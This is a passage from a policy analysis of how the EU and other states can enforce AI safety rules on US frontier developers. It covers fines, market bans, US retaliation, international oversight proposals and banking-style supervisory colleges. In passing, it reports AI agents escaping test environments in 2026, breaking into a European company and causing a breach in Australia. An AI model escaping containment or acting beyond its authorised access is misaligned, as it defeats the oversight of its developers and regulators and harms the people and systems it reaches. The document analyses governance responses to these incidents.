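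By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a market restriction or a fine against either company, and it may not do so for some time. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A case that began now and moved at that pace would end in late 2028.

### Fines compared with lost sales

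Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.59 billion, so the largest fine the Commission could impose on it in 2026 is about $138 million. At its average third-quarter rate, the company earns that much in about 18 hours.

The limit will rise in January, when 2026 becomes the preceding financial year. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is almost $1 billion. If the Commission has a case, it can threaten a fine at least seven times as large by waiting a few weeks.

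Closing the market would cost Anthropic its European sales. There seems to be no public figure for these, but economic output allows a rough estimate. Anthropic does not offer its service in China or Russia, and the EU produces about a third of the output of the remaining countries outside the United States. If Anthropic's foreign sales were proportional to economic output, the EU would account for about a tenth of its total revenue. The table shows how the comparison changes with other shares.

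| Assumed EU share of revenue | EU sales in 2025 | EU sales, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $230 million | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | $459 million | $3.3 billion |
| 20% | $918 million | $6.6 billion |
| One third (roughly all foreign revenue in 2025) | $1.5 billion | $11.1 billion |
| *Largest fine on that revenue* | *$138 million* | *$1.0 billion* |

For a developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU, a year's sales there are worth more than three times the largest fine. The gap is smaller when measured in profit, because a developer that loses those sales no longer pays to serve those customers. But the market stays closed until the developer satisfies the Commission, while a fine is paid only once.

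A fine may be too small to change a developer's plans. Suppose that delaying a new model by a month for extra tests would cost Anthropic 10% of that month's revenue, or about $570 million at the third-quarter rate. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests and risk a $138 million fine. Even if the maximum fine were $1 billion, it would skip them if it thought the chance of having to pay that amount was below 57%. Anthropic would also have to consider its reputation, particularly during a share sale.

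Other EU laws allow larger fines, such as up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. In spring 2026 the Commission said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under that law, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. That would give the Commission another way to act against OpenAI, but the law was written to address harm to a platform's users and may be of little help with an agent that escapes during a test.

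### Evidence, staff and access to models

The AI Office can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but first it has to find out that something is missing. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, but employees in California could probably decline without much legal risk. American officials are better placed to find missing information. Lancieri and colleagues explain that the CLOUD Act lets them use a warrant or subpoena to obtain data that a US company stores in any country.

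The office also has few people for the work. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the Commission has since been adding 38 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Officials have also had trouble gaining access to models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, after four or five meetings about it (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP).

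The EU's cybersecurity agency got permission to test Mythos after months of negotiation. The US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), and a European official said this could happen again.

Article 92 has a serious weakness. If the US government required a licence to show a model to foreigners and refused to grant one, the developer could not obey both it and the Commission. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing access, but that would punish it for following its home state's law and would not get the model tested. The Commission could still ban the model from the EU market, though an export ban might already have kept it out.

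### Models that are not for sale

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to tests that escape the test environment, as several did this year.

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, though they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, say that the act doesn't cover testing and leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.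 Will they?*.

Legal scholars are divided too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Matteo Pistillo concluding that the act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around placing something on a market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

The Commission's reading is reasonable when an agent breaks into a European company, since the exemption seems to exist for research that stays in the laboratory. But if the duty begins only when the agent escapes, officials have no power to inspect the test beforehand. The main sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, also does nothing if the model was never on it, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has switched to a different model.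 The Commission might restrict the developer's other products instead, but it would probably have to show that those models broke the rules too.

Google took advantage of a similar gap earlier with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use exception in copyright law, and then made the service available in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues argue that Google avoided European copyright liability because the copying took place elsewhere. A developer that trains and tests its models at home could likewise keep much of its riskiest work outside European law, even without planning to.

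### Users who depend on the service

OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March 2023, the day after the order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools to bypass blocks.

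The quick recovery suggests that the 2023 ban did little lasting damage, partly because people evaded it. A ban now would probably do more harm, because companies have since built AI models into their software, and a hospital or tax office can't reasonably route its work through a hidden connection. These users could switch to a rival developer, so a ban on one company's product would be much easier to bear than a ban on several. After this year's incidents, though, the Commission might have similar complaints against all the leading American developers.

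### American retaliation

European regulators also have to consider how the United States will respond. The Trump administration made its opposition to foreign digital rules clear in 2025:

- On 21 February Trump signed a memorandum saying that he would consider tariffs in response to foreign governments' digital taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies.
- On 25 August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such rules.
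- On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation under Section 301, the US law on unfair foreign trade practices.
- On 16 December the US Trade Representative named nine companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course. Mistral was one of them.
- On 23 December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

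In February 2026, according to Reuters, the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that restrict how American technology companies handle data. That month, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed his fastest way of punishing a country for a regulator's decision, but he could still use Section 301, which requires an investigation first.

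These actions show that the United States is prepared to protect its technology companies abroad even when no American law is at stake. None of them was a response to enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, which had not begun. The threat to Mistral is a particular problem for the EU because it would penalize a European developer for the Commission's treatment of its American rivals.

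The threats have had mixed results. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Commission reportedly held back the Google fine for only a few days while it waited for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. In December it fined X despite warnings from American officials. Brazil's Supreme Court did not back down after the United States imposed tariffs of up to 50% in mid-2025, partly over court orders to American social networks, and financial sanctions on the judge who had blocked X.

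Economic size does not fully explain this, since Canada's economy is about as large as Brazil's. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, a far larger share than Brazil or the EU does. Host states that trade heavily with the United States may therefore be the least able to enforce rules against US developers. These cases are too few to establish that, and no one can count the investigations that officials quietly decided not to open.

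### What smaller states can do

#### Data protection orders

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023, four weeks after blocking it. Although OpenAI had no office in the country, the Garante had got the company to publish more information about its use of personal data, add an age check and give Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training.

Its later fine achieved much less. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and told it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then OpenAI had opened a European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator now leads most new GDPR cases against it. The earlier order worked because it immediately threatened OpenAI's access to Italian users, whereas the company could contest the fine for more than a year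 without losing that access.

Orders work less well when the company doesn't much value the market. In January 2025 the Garante acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. It had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy.

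#### Criminal law

A state can enforce its criminal law against individuals if they enter its territory. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Magistrates placed him under formal investigation over crimes that people had committed on the service. The following month, Telegram said it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. French police could arrest Durov because he had come to France, much as the officer of the *Lotus* had landed in Turkey.

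French prosecutors have also used criminal law against a frontier developer's product. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris office in an investigation that included Grok, xAI's chatbot. Such a search can recover only what the local office holds. Executives can stay in the United States, and extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. That requirement would limit a new offence like Australia's proposed "failure to prevent", at least while American law has no equivalent.

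#### Conditions in government contracts

A government can attach safety terms to its own purchases. It could require a developer to report any intrusion into government systems within 24 hours, accept outside tests and keep records of what its agents do. It needs no new law for this, and a developer that wants the business has to agree to the terms.

Contracts have an advantage over fines when the developer's assets are in California, because courts there may recognise an ordinary foreign judgment for breach of contract. The parties could agree in advance on a sum for late notification, but it should be close to a realistic estimate of the loss, because a sum far above any plausible loss might count as a penalty.

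The agreement covers only the developers a government buys from, so an Australian contract with Anthropic would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Small governments may also have to accept a supplier's standard terms, especially if they buy through a cloud company.

#### Acting together

Several regulators can bring cases against the same company, but this achieves little if none of them can reach its assets. For example, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have imposed more than €95 million in GDPR penalties on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU law does not apply to it, and it doesn't seem to have paid.

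Frontier developers would find them harder to ignore, because these companies want European customers and have staff in Europe. Smaller countries could gain more by jointly threatening to restrict sales than by combining their fines. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have about two thirds of the EU's economic output, so by the same rough method they might account for 7% of Anthropic's revenue. Each would be tempted to keep allowing sales while the others restricted them, particularly if the United States offered it better trade terms for doing so.

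### Whether one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices. A company that must meet a strict standard in a large market may find it cheaper to meet the same standard everywhere. If this happened with AI, the European Commission could protect people outside Europe, including Australians.

The effect occurs only when treating the strict market separately is expensive. Apple changed the iPhone's charging socket worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because making two versions would have been inconvenient. It opened the iPhone to rival app stores in the EU in 2024 because of another EU law, but kept them out in most other countries. Companies responded differently to the GDPR. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide in 2018, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion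 users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms to its American ones.

A developer normally trains one model for all its markets, so it would find it difficult to follow rules about training, security and early testing only for its European market. Rules about features, users' data or release dates are easy to apply to one region. The parts of the AI Act that matter most for dangerous behaviour are therefore the parts most likely to spread beyond Europe, if the Commission can enforce them.

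There is little direct evidence that they have spread. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice, but both had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the code existed. Lancieri and colleagues expect neither the EU nor the United States to impose its AI rules on the world, because other countries have too much at stake to accept them. They predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation. Their argument is theoretical and concerns governments, so companies could still adopt a single testing procedure for their own convenience. The agents' escapes during 2026 suggest that signing the code was not enough to make testing safe anywhere.

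### Whether companies withhold products

Critics of European rules argue instead that strict markets lose products. ITIF says Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Several other launches followed the same pattern.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
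| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

All four delayed products did eventually arrive. European law may not have been the only reason for each delay, as a young company like Anthropic may have started with English-speaking markets. Companies that blamed regulation mostly cited privacy or competition law, not the AI Act's safety rules. Permanent exclusions also exist. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, did not let individuals or companies based in the EU use the models directly, although they could use products that others had built with them.

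These examples date from when the leading developers were smaller and European sales were worth less to them. Anthropic now probably earns billions of dollars a year in the EU, so leaving would be expensive, but delaying a new model there by a few months might cost it little. A developer could use such delays to put pressure on the Commission, and European businesses would complain if their American competitors had a better model first.

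For a host state worried about safety, a delay has some value because users elsewhere discover a model's faults first.

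## Arguments for and against shared oversight

A host state can delay a product or ban it, but it has little power over what a developer does at home before the release. On 21 September 2026 a group made up mostly of host states asked for more. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. They are leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. They made three requests:

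1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

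A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatories, which did not include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged members to explore the proposed institution. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

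The statement is not binding, and it names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. If "deployment" means release to customers, the statement's first request would have done little about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was still evaluating that model internally. Albanese's name appeared on the list of signatories about two days after his office learned of the breach, though he may have agreed earlier to sign.

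There are at least three arguments for oversight by more than one state. Politicians often conflate them, but they start from different premises and support different institutions.

| Argument | Who has to take part | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk should have a say | Nearly every state | Warns members and hears their objections |
| A regulator that doesn't profit judges more fairly | Experts with no stake in any developer | Decides individual cases |
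| States will hold back if they can see others doing so | The home states of frontier developers | Checks that each state keeps its limits |

The institution proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian statement could bring states together and help verify what they do, but deciding individual cases isn't part of the proposal. One body can combine several tasks, as the IAEA does with its general conference of members and its inspectorate, but an objection to one task may not apply to the others.

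### A say for people who bear the risk

The democratic argument has three premises:

1. People whom others expose to a serious risk should have some say over it.
2. Frontier developers expose people in many countries to such a risk.
3. Most of those people have no effective say now. They can't vote in the developer's home state, and their own governments have little power over its internal tests.

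If these premises hold, the governments of exposed countries should take part in overseeing developers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, defended the second at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. He said the risks are global and individual countries cannot contain them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The incidents of 2026 support him only partly. OpenAI's agents crossed borders but seem to have done little lasting damage, so the case for a serious risk depends mainly on what more capable models might do.

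A say could range from a right to receive warnings to a veto, and the argument doesn't establish which form it should take or how to divide votes. Kenya and Iceland both signed the September statement, but Kenya has more than 100 times as many people. Some governments would also be doubtful representatives of the people at risk, because their citizens can't vote them out.

Governments that object on grounds of sovereignty deny that exposure to a risk entitles foreigners to a say in how a state governs companies on its own territory. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language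 report.

The best reply to a sovereignty objection is that the exposed country has sovereignty too, an argument the United States once made itself. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which held in 1941 that a state has no right to let its territory be used this way when the injury abroad is serious and the evidence is clear. The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter. Canada had agreed to the arbitration beforehand, so it had used its sovereignty to accept a limit. But the tribunal was dealing with proven damage, and a government is less likely to accept limits on a company because of harm that may never happen.

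One argument against shared oversight is that it could come too late to be of much use. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon change the companies' behaviour.

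Governments could enforce existing law while they negotiate. Existing law is weakest on internal tests, where this year's incidents began. Some agreements have also come quickly. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but governments took only five months after Chernobyl to agree on a duty to warn each other. They could therefore probably agree on a right to warnings much sooner than on a body with votes and inspectors.

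### A regulator that does not share the profit

The argument from impartiality starts with the home government's incentives:

1. Officials are more likely to tolerate harm when their own country earns the profit and other countries suffer.
2. Home governments are in this position with their AI developers.
3. An international body could judge the same conduct without that bias.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. The EU's data protection board repeatedly increased low fines proposed by Ireland and added fines where Ireland had proposed none, but the US Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June despite the lost sales. The second premise is easier to accept, particularly in the case of Canada, which is investing public money in Cohere.

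The third premise conflicts with the democratic argument, because countries that bear the risk without sharing the profit are not impartial either. In the earlier threshold model, when a third of use was abroad, a host state erred more by being too eager to act than the home state did by being too reluctant. Letting a majority of host states decide could therefore lead to worse decisions. The impartiality argument instead supports a small expert body whose staff have secure jobs and don't depend on any developer or its government.

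A shared oversight body could be captured, meaning that it could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees. It would need people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers. It might hire from the companies, rely on their test results and come to share their outlook. Powerful member states could also use appointments or budgets to protect their own firms. This has some precedent at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, where some national delegations have included employees of shipping companies.

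Defenders of shared oversight can reply that a developer needs influence over only one government to capture a national regulator, whereas an international body has members with conflicting interests. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Under majority voting, a developer has to win over many members, but if decisions must be unanimous, one friendly government can block them, which leaves the developer at least as well placed as it was under a national regulator.

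Even an honest oversight body might entrench today's leading AI developers. OpenAI can pay for months of outside tests more easily than a new company can, so strict rules may keep competitors out. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk came from a handful of companies and countries holding far more powerful AI than others. He called open-source models important tools against this, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported that his company had used a Chinese model to respond to OpenAI's agents because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in whether an international body restricts them.

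The usual reply is to apply expensive duties only to the most capable models and to pay for some of the testing with public money. The September statement also asks for wider access to expertise, so its signatories had considered the problem. But a capability threshold protects small developers better than serious challengers, whose models must eventually cross it. In 2025 Bengio and others proposed that mid-sized economies develop advanced models together. They warned, in a note quoted by the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), that countries without such models or the hardware to train them would have to "choose between dependence and weakness". A joint project like this might have to seek approval from a body in which the United States and China had the most influence.

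### Restraint that other states can see

Rivalry between home states is the basis of the assurance argument, which has four premises:

1. Each home state would rather that all of them restrained their developers than that none did.
2. Each fears restraining its own developers while the others carry on.
3. None can at present reliably check what the others' developers are doing.
4. An inspection system could show them, at an acceptable cost.

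Suppose there are two such states. The table gives one state's gain in each case, again in invented numbers.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the other state restrains its developers, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above two thirds. Inspectors could give each state that much confidence without any power to punish, and the system would need only the home states as members. Australia and Norway could stay outside and still benefit, but they would have no say in the limits, which the home states might set to suit themselves.

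This reasoning fails if a state gains most by racing while the other holds back. Suppose a large lead brings military or commercial dominance, so it is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. Trump seems to see the contest this way, since he told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there.

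With those numbers, a state might promise restraint and then cheat, because undetected cheating is worth 5 and honest restraint is worth 4. Detection can still deter cheating if it comes early enough. If the other state discovers a secret programme before it succeeds, it starts racing too, and both end up with 2. When the probability of this is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 once *d* is above one third. The required probability would be higher if successful cheating were worth more than 5.

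Promises offer much less protection without inspection. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Cheating is therefore a much stronger objection to a simple pledge than to the inspections the assurance argument recommends, provided that inspectors can find what a state wants to hide.

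Inspectors might also leak secrets. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it. One reply is that inspectors may not need to see the weights. They could test the model on the developer's premises, and the developer could hide unrelated secrets, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows chemical plants to do. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tested unreleased American models, so developers accept some foreign access. But Britain is an American ally, and shared oversight would need inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trust. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos.

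Several Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so they would have less to lose from inspection than Anthropic or OpenAI. However, inspectors cannot recall a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded its weights.

### The American and Chinese positions

An inspection system that left out the United States and China would miss most frontier developers, and the US government opposes a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand, as 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait*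 (2026) reported. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but not to shared tests and incident reports, because those help people understand the technology better.

The United States already held this position in February 2025, when it and the UK refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, while Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

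The US government has been more willing to discuss sharing access to AI models than sharing oversight of them. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (News Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Officials in a partner country could study a model, but would have no say in how its developer trained or tested it. The incident channel with China is another exception to the American preference for acting alone, though a narrow one.

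China's public statements are more supportive of international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But China signed neither the September statement nor the later Paris Call, and news reports of Fu's and Xi's remarks mention no offer to admit foreign inspectors. China might also favour international rules because they would slow the leading American developers, although its own developers would have to follow them too.

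Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks trust between the two governments is very low. In Hendrix (2026), *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, he predicted that they would agree on little until a major incident forced them to. He also saw a common interest in stopping criminals from using AI against their citizens. In the same discussion, Graham Webster of Stanford University described an alternative called "AI safety in parallel", from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would take its own safety measures without a formal deal, while researchers and companies kept in contact. This needs less trust than a treaty, but it gives neither government much assurance about what the other is doing in secret.

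### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. So did ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News also counts Japan as an endorser, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* does not list it.

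ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will establish a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, and publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.
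- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and build ways to shut the systems down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call cannot be enforced, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A developer that ignored its commitments would mainly damage its reputation, unless a regulator such as the FTC treated the broken promise as deception.

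The criticism is fair, but a binding text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. The public repository could have some effect even without sanctions, because outsiders could compare developers and see whose results were missing. The promise on cross-border liability may be the most valuable to a host state. However, a breach as small as Australia's would hardly count as large-scale harm, and governments would still have to change their laws.

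### What developers asked for and what they would gain

OpenAI and Anthropic signed a declaration that their home country had not signed, which is consistent with what their chief executives told the Security Council in September. Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for a fast and accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

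Dario Amodei's requests, as Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reported them, were:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models and check each other's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying countries of serious incidents.

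News reports of the two speeches mention no request for an international body that could license a model or stop a training run. In June, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had warned G7 leaders that companies could not be left to govern AI alone, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Hassabis has also proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the industry, which would leave much of the work with the companies.

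The executives may well be sincere. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, which includes his own staff and shareholders. Common rules would also reduce the money a company loses by being cautious. A month's delay for extra tests might cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if customers could buy a better model elsewhere, but much less if every rival had to run the same tests.

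Developers can do some of this without a treaty. Altman told the Council that companies were not necessarily locked into a race, and that they had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Bengio went further and said the race was "not a law of nature", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. OpenAI's pauses this year partly support them, though a developer loses much less by stopping for a few weeks than by holding back for a year while a competitor sells a better model.

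International rules could also serve the companies' interests in less admirable ways. One standard would be cheaper to follow than separate laws in Europe, Australia and several US states, and companies might use a weak standard to argue against stricter national rules. Long negotiations would give legislators a reason to wait. Asking for regulation is also good publicity, especially for a company under investigation. Albanese announced the Medicare breach within about a day of Altman's request for rapid incident reporting. OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it told Australia.

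The burden a proposal would place on the company making it is probably a better guide to the company's sincerity than its speeches. A ban on developing biological weapons with AI would barely restrict Anthropic, because its terms of use already forbid this. Common tests would be a greater burden, but they would weigh more heavily on a small competitor. Prompt incident reports could embarrass the leading developers most, since they run the most capable agents, and foreign inspectors would put their secrets at risk. A developer that accepted prompt reporting and foreign inspection before its rivals did would give much better evidence that it meant what it said.

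## Joint oversight by national regulators

Bank supervisors have overseen multinational banks together since the 1970s without setting up an authority above their governments. They divide the work and share what they learn, and each keeps the legal powers its own country gave it. Governments could oversee AI developers in similar ways. The table compares five arrangements, including one that relies on outside researchers instead of officials.

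| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can order what | If the home regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory college (a standing group of the national regulators that oversee one firm) | Members see a shared file on the developer | The home regulator controls internal work, and each host controls its own market | Hosts can use the file to justify restricting sales |
| Testing by consent | The testing institute sees what the developer agrees to show | Nobody, unless the institute's government has other powers | Tests go on if the developer agrees and the home state allows them |
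| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see internal systems, and the public sees their reports | Nobody | Evaluators can still publish |
| Mutual recognition | One state tests, and the others see the result | Each state controls its own market | A weak test at home can open every market |
| Peer review | Examiners from other states see how the regulator works | Nobody | Examiners criticise it in public |

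### How bank supervisors divide the work

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York, and banks that had paid Herstatt in German marks that day had not yet received their dollars. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* describes how confusion over the bank's debts led the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from rich countries, to agree on who should supervise international banks. The committee adopted this agreement, the Concordat, in 1975.

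The revised version, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), aims to ensure that no foreign office of a bank escapes supervision and that the supervision is adequate. Responsibility depends on whether the office is a branch, which is legally part of the bank, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company.

| | Solvency (can it cover its losses?) | Liquidity (can it pay its debts on time?) |
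|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly home supervisor | Mainly host supervisor |
| Subsidiary | Both | Mainly host supervisor |

The home supervisor also monitors the whole group's risks worldwide. A host supervisor should tell the home supervisor immediately about serious problems in a foreign office. The home supervisor should tell the host about problems in the parent bank that are likely to affect that office. A host that finds home supervision inadequate should discourage the bank from operating in its country, forbid it if the law allows, or set conditions. The Concordat was a set of recommended practices and was not legally binding.

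The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exposed the weakness of this system. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran it largely from London. Luxembourg's small supervisor couldn't oversee a group that did almost all its business elsewhere. The 1983 Concordat had warned that holding companies could get in the way of supervision, but no home authority was able to act on this warning in BCCI's case. Supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, but no member had a full view of the bank, which was hiding a huge fraud. Regulators closed it in July 1991, when it had offices in about 70 countries.

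The following year the committee turned some of its principles into standards that supervisors "expect each other to observe", as the Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) puts it. There are four:

- A capable home authority supervises the whole banking group.
- Home and host authorities both consent before a bank opens a foreign office.
- The home authority can collect information from its banks' foreign offices.
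- A host that finds any of these conditions unmet can restrict or forbid the office.

The last standard gives a host some influence over a negligent home supervisor, whose banks could lose access to London or New York.

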